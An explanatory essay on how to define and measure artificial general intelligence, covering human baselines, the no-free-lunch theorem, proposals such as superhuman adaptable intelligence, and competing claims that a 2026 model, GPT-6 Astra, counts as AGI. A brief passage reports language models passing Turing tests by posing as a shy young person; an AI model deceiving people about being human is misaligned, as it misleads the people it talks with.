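An examiner who fails a system for storing its memories in a built-in notebook instead of in the network adds an implementation criterion to a definition that is supposed to be about abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues make the better objection that such workarounds use a lot of computation and break down over weeks of work. Examiners can test for this breakdown by asking the system for an address a month after the user gave it, with thousands of other conversations in between.

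The best evidence that a human test is valid for machines would be that its scores predict what they can do outside the test. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that can't plan will struggle with long projects, and that one with poor social understanding will do badly in complicated dealings with people, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate these links. Morris and colleagues likewise say that, without such research, users may not know what a high or low score on a cognitive ability means in practice. Researchers could give several dozen systems a memory test and a month of real office work, then see whether the systems with the worst memory scores were the ones that lost track of the work.

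## Objections to using humans as the measure of generality

Some critics think that matching people is the wrong thing to measure, however valid the test. Some of them find "human" too vague to be a standard, and others deny that human intelligence is general.

### Which human

The average adult is a low standard for any skill that takes training. Most adults can't play the violin, so a machine could play better than the average adult and still play badly. Matching the best expert in every field is a very high standard, which no person meets.

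Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets the standard near the top of human ability. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. One test he suggests is to train a system only on what people knew by 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Nearly everyone alive in 1915 would have failed this test, so Hassabis is comparing AI with the whole human species, including its rarest members.

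Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. Of five families of definition, the claim held only under the one based on performance. It did not hold under three others, and for the economic family there was too little evidence that machines were replacing workers.

Defenders of the human standard usually answer complaints about vagueness by saying that the standard can be made precise. The Forecasting Research Institute specified the 90th-percentile professional, and Burnell and colleagues specified a representative sample of adults with an upper secondary education. This answers the charge that "human-level" is meaningless, but it doesn't show which group is the right one. A hospital that wants to replace its night-shift radiologist can compare the machine with that radiologist,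 but AGI has no single purpose that would determine which people to compare it with.

### Specialists shaped by evolution

*The Relativity of AGI* adds that even a fixed human baseline wouldn't be a standard of generality, because people are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and fail at others that machines do easily, such as large-scale arithmetic. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, develop this objection in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*.

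Goldfeder and colleagues think people call human intelligence general for two reasons. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, such as planning a trip, judging distances and walking over rough ground. They reply that evolution selected these skills because they helped people survive, and that it is circular to call the resulting list "general" and then praise humans for covering it. Computers mastered chess long before robots could walk well, even though people find walking easier, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

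The second reason is that people can train for any speciality, from plumbing to medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues use the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He shows how far human training can go, but today it isn't very difficult to write a program that plays much better than he does. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun remarks that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. He says this is because the brain can't hold enough of the branching sequences of possible moves in memory.

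Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only for a human, not objectively. But chess programs are also good only by comparison. Perfect play would be an absolute standard, and nobody knows how far the best programs fall short of it. The example shows that human ability has limits people seldom notice, but not that "general" is the wrong word. In ordinary English the word rarely means "unlimited", and a general practitioner, for example, doesn't perform heart surgery. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the wording of a field's goal matters. In their view, the belief that humans are general has led researchers to define AGI as a copy of human abilities, which is far too modest a goal.

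LeCun had made the same argument on a podcast in December 2025, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the public quarrel that followed. Hassabis wrote that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, is success across all computable environments. Hassabis used general intelligence to mean the weaker ability to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains qualify because they are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program because their memory never runs out.

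Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but say that even if they were, finite memory, time and attention would limit people to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They write that "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots."

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is also weak because carrying out a program isn't the same as learning to solve a problem. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program step by step, as Searle does in his Chinese room, without having learned to solve the problem themselves. A cheap laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, and nobody thinks this makes it generally intelligent.

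Hassabis's better argument is that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He also counts the tools that people build to extend what they can learn. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation as something animals do far better than humans, but humans built sonar. If such tools count, human intelligence is much broader than the example of Carlsen suggests, though a fair comparison would then have to let machines use tools too.

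### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

LeCun and Hassabis, on opposite sides of this debate, both cite the no-free-lunch theorem. LeCun takes it to mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, and Hassabis accepts that it implies every finite system must specialise to some degree.

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the best-known version in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It concerns search, such as looking for the lowest point in a landscape by checking one place at a time. There is a finite set of places and a finite set of possible heights, and a problem f assigns a height to every place. For any two search methods a₁ and a₂, any number of checks m, and any sequence of heights d:

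Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), adding up over every possible problem f

Here P is the probability that the method finds that sequence of heights in its first m checks, not counting repeat visits. Since the totals are equal for every sequence, the two methods do equally well on average by any measure based on the heights they find. So on average, a method that always moves uphill is as good at finding low points as one that always moves downhill, and neither does better than random search.

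*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) illustrates the no-free-lunch argument for learning with the colour of the sky. Suppose the sky can be blue or green on each of four days, which makes 16 possible histories. A learner sees the first three days and predicts the fourth. Whatever it has seen, exactly two histories fit, one with a blue fourth day and one with a green fourth day. If all 16 are equally likely, every learner is right half the time, even one that predicts green after three blue skies. With ten possible colours, every learner would be wrong nine times in ten.

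The theorem assumes that all histories are equally likely, and therefore that the past is no guide to the future, which is not true of the real world. Wolpert and Macready themselves explain that a method's average performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is likely to meet. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that ignoring the world's structure would make general intelligence futile, "which contradicts our experience".

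In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tested how much structure real problems share. Real data compress easily because they contain patterns, while the chance that a program can shorten a random string by even 21 bits is at most about one in a million. Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into the form of pictures and gave them to neural networks designed for images. The networks still learned real patterns. One learner with a preference for simple patterns can therefore do well in many apparently unrelated fields.

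This doesn't prove that a learner can do well at everything. Lattimore and Hutter showed that some method beats chance if simpler problems are more likely, but they call this result "extremely weak" because it doesn't show how much better than chance the method does. They also note that even when some problems are more likely than others, there are cases where all methods perform equally well on average.

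Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that any definition of AGI covering everything computable is infeasible. They add that a system that divided finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This would be true if every task had to be learned separately, but a child who learns to count can use the skill in cooking, music and football. Their argument also does not apply to Legg and Hutter's definition, which weights environments unequally and scores an agent without requiring it to succeed in all of them.

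The theorem also doesn't explain why people are bad at chess, a game with simple rules and a lot of structure. LeCun's explanation, that people have too little memory for it, is better evidence of human specialisation than the theorem is.

### "Anything important"

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes. One runs from systems that can already do tasks to systems that can learn them. The other is the range of tasks, which they divide into four categories. The table gives an example definition for each category, based on their descriptions.

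| Range of tasks | Example | Do or learn |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Do |
| Anything important | Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal | Learn |
| Anything humans can do | Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated adult | Do |
| Anything important that humans can do | OpenAI's charter | Do |

They say a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. In their view, Legg and Hutter's definition isn't feasible, and the one from Hendrycks and colleagues is inconsistent because it calls human abilities general. They fault the charter's definition for covering only some tasks and for requiring an endless series of benchmarks.

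Their alternative is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns, and it wouldn't have to master every human task at once. They expect specialized systems to do better in practice, citing AlphaFold's success at predicting protein structures, and want one AI to fold proteins and a different one to fold laundry.

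They allow that a general system might match AlphaFold if it sent different tasks to specialised parts of itself. This exception makes their prediction hard to test, because they could describe any successful general system as a collection of specialists. Goldblum and colleagues see the opposite trend in the history of machine learning, where one network design, the transformer, now does jobs that used to need separate kinds of program.

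SAI also has some of the problems it is meant to avoid. Measuring the speed of learning still requires somebody to choose a sample of tasks. Speed alone favours a system that starts with more knowledge. For example, a machine that had read thousands of Finnish novels would learn a Finnish dialect quickly. Chollet's formula therefore accounts for what a learner already knows.

The biggest gap in the definition of SAI is that it leaves "useful" undefined. Goldfeder and colleagues need the word to exclude endless pointless tasks. They admit that they haven't defined it, and mention economic value and agreement within society as candidates. Both depend on what people want, so human judgement still decides which tasks count. Human performance also still sets the level to beat on any task that people can do. SAI stops using humans as the standard only for tasks that nobody can do, such as predicting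 the shape of a protein in seconds.

### Abilities that people lack

A test made up of human abilities would miss any skill that humans lack. In 1984, the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed a wider view in a paper on "the structure of the space of possible minds". Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, explains that this space includes the minds that evolved on Earth, any that evolved elsewhere or could have evolved, and every kind of AI that people might build. Sloman rejected the idea of one major boundary between things with minds and things without, writing that "there are many discontinuities" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2022).

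If Sloman is right, "human-level" describes one region of a large space of possible minds, and a machine could develop a great deal without getting any closer to it. But there is no agreed way to classify the minds in that space. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) surveys attempts to do so and starts from the assumption that all minds are software, which Searle would have rejected. Sloman's idea is a good reason to record a machine's unusual abilities separately, but it doesn't supply another standard for AGI.

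The human standard may also influence what engineers build. Hayes and Ford raised this objection to the Turing test in their comparison with artificial flight, and Erik Brynjolfsson's 2022 paper on the Turing Trap makes an economic version of it. A machine that copies what workers do can replace them, which weakens their power to bargain for a share of the gains, whereas one that does something they can't makes them more productive, and employers still need them. For example, a program that reads X-rays as a radiologist does competes with the radiologist, while one that detects a disease no human eye can see gives the radiologist something new to offer.

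Testing AI against humans doesn't require it to imitate them. AlphaGo was tested against human champions, and it beat them partly with moves that no human expert would have played. Dropping the human standard wouldn't necessarily avoid the trap, because a system that learned to exceed people at every task, as SAI requires, would threaten their bargaining power more than one that equalled them. Whether employers use machines to replace workers or to assist them depends on costs, taxes and law as well as on how researchers define AGI.

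### Goals that move

LeCun recalls that science fiction writers such as Isaac Asimov had people test a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve an integral, a problem in calculus. Computers now do this routinely, and nobody regards it as a sign of general intelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, says he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. But he now thinks they lack the ability to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs.

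Hassabis's standard for AGI has risen too. AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go in 2016, and he now asks whether a machine could invent a game as elegant as Go, which very few people could do.

Critics have reason to suspect that some researchers will never accept any machine as intelligent. But people may also revise a test because they have learned something from it. It would have been stubborn, for example, to keep chess as a test of general intelligence after Deep Blue won. Researchers have also made the goal easier for machines to reach, for example by dropping car repair and other physical work from the list of tasks.

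Measuring AI against humans makes it especially tempting to move the goal, because people often look for intelligence in whatever machines can't yet do. Chollet accepts that the goal will move but gives it a definite end. In his view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can create a test that is easy for people but impossible for AI. A forecaster who wants a fixed goal can write down the tasks, the pass mark and the year of the human baseline before seeing the results.

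### The case for dropping the goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that pursuing AGI worsens six existing problems in AI research, and that better definitions wouldn't be enough to solve them.

The term AGI can make laboratories seem to share a goal when one means an automated office worker and another an artificial scientist. A vague goal encourages bad science, because researchers can interpret almost any result as progress towards it and nobody can prove them wrong. Researchers may also present their choice of goal as purely technical, even though deciding which abilities count as intelligence involves values. Money and luck can make a goal popular without good reasons. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that economic value deserves the priority OpenAI's charter gives it.

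They call another problem "generality debt", by analogy with technical debt, the shortcuts in software that programmers have to fix later. A company that sells a hospital a "general" assistant can put off deciding what it is for. Somebody then has to find out which tasks it does safely, perhaps after doctors have begun to rely on it. The last problem is exclusion. The people AGI is supposed to serve and the experts in the fields it is supposed to master have little say in the goal. Computing power is so expensive that a few large companies make most of the decisions.

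Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals instead of one, chosen by a wider range of people. They consider the reply that researchers should improve the definition of AGI instead, and credit Morris and colleagues with improving it. They admit they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the problems. But they think that any single goal conflicts with having many, and that "intelligence" and "generality" have such strong associations that even a careful definition will add to hype.

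The argument Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make against AGI as a goal is strongest for research with a definite use. A team trying to detect sepsis early needs targets for missed cases and false alarms, and gains nothing by calling its work a step towards AGI. The argument is weaker for research on breadth, such as whether one system can apply what it learns from medicine to engineering. That is a specific scientific question, and researchers would need some word for the subject even if they stopped using "AGI". If the field must have one overall goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, but that goal is at least as vague and open to dispute as AGI.

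Aguilera Briones doubts that more evidence about machines will end the dispute over AGI, and compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy, which people use to praise as well as to describe. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a similar comparison with privacy and fairness, and they don't think such disagreement is always bad. People still use both words, and lawmakers who need a precise definition write one.

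### The one agreed example

The best argument for the human standard is that people are the only example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts. Hassabis calls the brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far", and says we can't be sure a system is fully general until it can match everything brains are known to do. Matching people is therefore a cautious test for confirming that AGI exists. Failing at some human tasks wouldn't rule out a general intelligence that works differently, just as failing to pass for a person in Turing's game didn't rule out a thinking machine.

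Human tasks also matter to the people who pay for AI, use it and live with its effects. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on this when they limit SAI to useful tasks.

LeCun rejects the word "general" but still compares machines with animals and humans. He uses "advanced machine intelligence" for the kind of intelligence seen in both, and has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

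An agreed example also helps researchers spot a bad measure, such as the test on which people and Q-learning got similar scores. A measure of learning speed would be just as suspect if it ranked a spam filter above a surgeon. This check works only where people already agree on the ranking, and it does not help compare two machines that both learn faster than any person.

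## Claims that AGI has arrived

In their October 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the chatbots of the day were already AGI, even though these chatbots made up references and often got sums wrong. They expected people to look back on the chatbots as the first AGI, just as people now call ENIAC, built in 1945, the first general-purpose electronic computer even though later computers outdid it.

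Those who claimed that AGI had arrived mainly cited language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains that developers train a language model only to predict the next word, but doing this well takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. For example, continuing a story in which someone leaves ice cream in a hot car requires knowing that heat melts ice cream. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks.

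People can still reason after losing language. Brain damage can leave someone unable to speak or understand words but still able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean division between language and reasoning, and that they can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

This argument succeeds if AGI requires only breadth. By that definition, though, AGI arrived when machines were still bad at most of the tasks they attempted, and knowing that a system was AGI would not help an employer much in judging whether it could do the accounts. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view, so he cannot count any later model as the first AGI.

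### The case in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that machines now have both the breadth and the depth. The four are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

They don't say how many tasks count as "almost all" because they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary. A system needs enough breadth and depth, and clear cases show roughly how much is enough. People have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't, just as some men are plainly bald and others plainly aren't, though nobody can say how many hairs make the difference.

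Chen and colleagues then say that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, universality or superintelligence, since no person has any of these. They also say it doesn't require similarity to humans, so a machine may reach its answers in its own way.

They sort their evidence into three levels of increasing difficulty. At the first, which they call the Turing-test level, a system can converse and reason about as well as an ordinary person. At the second, it performs like a human expert in several fields. They think current models have reached both. Reaching the third, superhuman level would be further evidence, but they don't require it because people don't reach it either. They treat no single test as decisive and rely on accumulated evidence, as people do when they judge one another's intelligence by conversation and problem-solving.

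Much of the article answers objections, and the philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes several of the answers in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Chen and colleagues respond to the complaint that language models make things up by saying that people have false memories too, and often assert them confidently. Some critics object that models need far more data than children, and they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. They also argue that an intelligent system doesn't have to set its own goals, since the Oracle of Delphi answered only when asked, and that it doesn't need a body, since people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio.

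The answer about chess is right if intelligence is skill, but it wouldn't persuade Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill and would call the faster learner more intelligent. The answer about false memories is weaker. A commenter on the Daily Nous post points out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge ends, and that her mistakes would probably fall beyond that point. A model that is wrong no more often than the professor could still be much less useful if it gave no warning of where it was likely to be wrong.

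### What the critics replied

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their response in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the definition of AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. In their account, some people later weakened it to mean high benchmark scores, and others to mean the ability to do a large share of paid work.

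Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI, the first on record, was about usefulness in industrial and military operations, so defining AGI by work is as old as the term. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object to judging intelligence by behaviour without attention to the mechanism behind it, but they also cite as an original standard the definition by Legg and Hutter, who said they didn't care about the mechanism.

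Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a better argument against benchmarks. Developers train models on material that closely resembles the tests, and performance can then fall in real settings that differ only slightly from them. They mention medical models that stay accurate when the examiner removes information they should have needed, which suggests the models were relying on something other than the patient's case. They also argue that generally intelligent machines should be having a larger effect on the economy, and cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. But this is a forecast, and slow adoption could produce the same figure even if the machines were excellent.

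They cite a study of news sites by Loru and colleagues, including Quattrociocchi, to show that matching answers can hide different processes. They say the models often matched human evaluators' verdicts while using different criteria. But in the study's direct comparison of the models with ordinary people, both the answers and the methods differed.

Like Block, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects in a comment on the Daily Nous post that an unintelligent lookup table could meet the definition. He also rejects the charge of bias against machines. He argues that knowing a human brain produced an answer is relevant evidence about what the answer shows. He compares this to shopping for fruit, which a shopper can recognize at a glance in a grocery shop but would be right to inspect more closely if they knew that many people were making convincing imitations.

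Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can be stronger evidence in one case than in another. A stranger who explains a tax form clearly can almost certainly follow a joke too, but nobody has established such links between abilities in machines. So Chen and colleagues are wrong to treat demands for more evidence from machines as a double standard. This is a reason to test machines more widely, but the lookup table doesn't show that a language model would fail the wider tests.

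Another philosopher, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric to include physical tasks. They could avoid this inconsistency by saying from the start that they mean only mental tasks, as Morris and colleagues do. *Turing cycles* objects to the question of whether AGI has arrived, because human-level intelligence is "a complicated grab bag of abilities" and the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

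### Which disagreements are about facts

An experiment could show that one side is wrong in a factual disagreement about how a machine will behave, but people who disagree about what a word means can predict the result equally well and still disagree afterwards.

By this test, the dispute about bodies is about what words mean, since everybody knows that a chatbot has no body. The dispute about learning is mostly about what words mean too, because both sides accept that models read far more than any child hears. Whether a general intelligence must set its own goals is partly a question of fact. Will Conner, another commenter on the Daily Nous post, suggests that a generally intelligent system has to form new goals when its situation changes and pursue them adaptively. If he is right, a machine that only answers questions should fail at certain tasks, such as running a shop when a supplier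 goes bankrupt, and researchers can check whether it does.

How well models handle unfamiliar problems and long projects is an empirical question, and the answer changes quickly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics, partly on the grounds that some may have gone unsolved because they were obscure rather than difficult. The Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move, is famous, so obscurity cannot explain why it stayed open. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI disclosed an AI-generated proof for it in September 2026.

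A frequently quoted survey also leaves the question open. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the views of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76 per cent thought that scaling up the approaches then current was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method of reaching AGI, and respondents had to decide for themselves what AGI meant. Someone who thought that larger models would need a new kind of memory would have answered "unlikely", and so might someone who thought that AGI had to be conscious. The survey also predates the models of late 2026, so it doesn't show what respondents would say about them.

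### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on this model as the one that marked AGI's arrival. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

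News reports differed about what OpenAI itself was claiming. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI said Astra probably marked the start of AGI, which Franzen defines in the words of the company's charter. But Horne (2026) says in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI wasn't officially calling it AGI. Brockman had been less definite in an interview recorded before the launch. Bu reports in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”* that he said AI would cross most people's threshold for AGI with the previous model, Astra or the next one.

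Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He had said so before. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that he didn't mention this standard in September. In August he had told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI already existed for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. "AGI for certain tasks" is close to a contradiction, because generality distinguishes AGI from a chess program.

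Huang sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, more than 100,000 of them, so he had a reason to praise the result. His word is therefore poor evidence, though he may be right. Nobody had yet shown that Astra could meet the standard he set in March, and another AI had done badly at running a much smaller business. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes a shop in San Francisco that this AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, granted staff leave too freely and lost $62,000 in four months.

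Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI" by the standard of a well-educated adult. He had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. He was not using Astra, so his experience shows little about that model.

Halperin would look for signs of AGI in real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). As a rule of thumb, he says each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise real rates by about one point, so if investors expected growth of 10 per cent a year, real rates would be near 10 per cent. This is a sensible test of whether investors expect explosive economic growth. It can't show whether a machine is generally intelligent, because a machine could be as capable as an educated adult but too expensive or too tightly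 regulated to transform the economy.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which supports research on general intelligence, compared Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It concluded that no test is generally accepted. In some rows of its table, including Turing's imitation game, the only entry for Astra is "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from older models. The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. A more capable internal model had found the Navier–Stokes proof that was in the news that week, and Astra had formalised and verified it.

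One test in the comparison is a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage. They would count success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. According to Roytburg, the list is meant to make the standard of a well-educated adult concrete, and includes mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Most well-educated adults could do the first two, but hardly any could write the screenplay, so a machine that failed that task might still match nearly all of them.

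In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that safety concerns had led OpenAI to abandon the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It also reported warnings from independent researchers that GPT-6 Astra's record scores depended on heavily optimised prompts. That criticism fits the model's best score on ARC-AGI-3 less well, because the adapter used there preserved the model's own reasoning and gave it no advice about the games.

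### One model under five criteria

Applying the definitions to a single model is a good way to compare them, because the differences in verdict then come from the definitions. The table shows how GPT-6 Astra measured up to each definition in the weeks after its release.

| Criterion | Direct test of Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passing for a person in a typed conversation | None in the AGI Society's comparison | Probably met |
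| Outperforming people at most paid work | Some computer and office tasks | Not met |
| Learning new skills as efficiently as people | Unfamiliar video games | Met for the games, open for other skills |
| Full marks on a battery of human mental tests | None | Unknown |
| Self-awareness | None in the AGI Society's comparison | Unknown |

The verdict on Astra's conversational ability is inferred from tests of other models. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both passed three-party Turing tests when instructed to play a shy young person, and Astra is a much more capable successor. The main doubt is whether Astra would follow such instructions as readily, since developers can train a model to admit that it is an AI. If it refused to pretend to be human, it would fail the test, but that would not show a lack of intelligence.

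Tests of paid work have produced scores for AI systems but few of the comparisons with people that the charter requires. According to OpenAI figures collected by the AGI Society, Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use; 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of complex professional tasks; and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which resembles office work. The last score doesn't prove that Astra is worse than an office worker, who might also fail many of the tasks. But somebody would have to give people the same tasks to support a claim that Astra can "outperform" them.

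Reliability is a clearer weakness. Huxiu reports that Astra can work on its own for 12 hours with a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes with an 80 per cent success rate. Few employers would keep a bookkeeper who got half of the monthly accounts wrong. The charter also covers all economically valuable work, including physical work that Astra can't do, such as lifting a patient or mending a roof. Many people apply the charter only to work at a computer. Astra comes much closer to that standard, but these scores don't show that it has met it.

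By contrast, Goertzel criticized Astra after using it, telling Musser that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Yet a machine that did everything a capable scientist could do, but faster, would satisfy most definitions that use people as the standard. Goertzel was describing only the tasks he had tried, and his complaint about creativity suggests that he wants a machine to do more than match ordinary human work.

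Astra's best result is in learning, where it got a near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the adapter. These games can't show whether it could learn a trade or a language with as little practice as a person needs. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, would also take into account the text Astra was trained on. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do, and from far less text than they read. Taken literally, this standard excludes people too.

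Astra cannot be judged on the human test battery, because neither Hendrycks and colleagues' framework nor Burnell and colleagues' had scores for a model that new. Astra would presumably earn full marks in mathematics and reading, as GPT-5 did. The uncertain area is storing long-term memories. GPT-5 scored zero there, and the verdict on Astra may depend on whether notes in a file count as long-term memory.

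No one has established whether Astra has any of the three parts of self-awareness: knowledge of its own habits, monitoring of its own thinking, and consciousness. Researchers could fairly easily test the first two with the methods they have used on other models. There is no accepted experiment for consciousness, so anyone who includes it in the definition of AGI can't say whether Astra, or even a far better model, qualifies.

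Brockman and Huang could therefore defend their claims by choosing learning efficiency as the criterion for AGI and accepting the games as sufficient evidence. A critic could agree with them about every score in the table and just as honestly reject the claims by choosing paid work as the criterion.

### Why the argument is loudest now

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with people who conclude from disputes like this that "AGI" never meant anything. He points out that a vague target looks more ambiguous as one gets closer to it, so confusion now doesn't show that the term was always meaningless.

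The exact border of AGI didn't matter in 1997, because no existing machine was close to it. Deep Blue clearly wasn't AGI, and a machine able to learn any job clearly would have been. Similarly, a driver leaving Paris for the Alps doesn't need to know exactly where the mountains begin, but passengers could argue about it once they reach the foothills.

Huxiu instead concludes from the size of the same disputes that AGI hasn't arrived, arguing that people would have stopped disagreeing if a machine had really crossed the threshold. That would follow if the threshold were sharp and everyone could see it. If it is blurred, people will disagree both when machines are just short of it and when they are just past it, so the disagreement is evidence that machines are near the threshold but doesn't show which side they are on. Brockman was unsure which of three successive models would cross most people's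 threshold, as one would expect near a blurred one.

Irving's point explains only part of the disagreement. It applies to people who mean the same thing by AGI but are unsure where it begins. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI came with the first large language models, and someone who thinks AGI must be conscious mean different things by the term. The first kind of dispute should fade as machines improve, but the second won't, because no improvement in what a machine can do will satisfy someone whose definition requires something other than ability.
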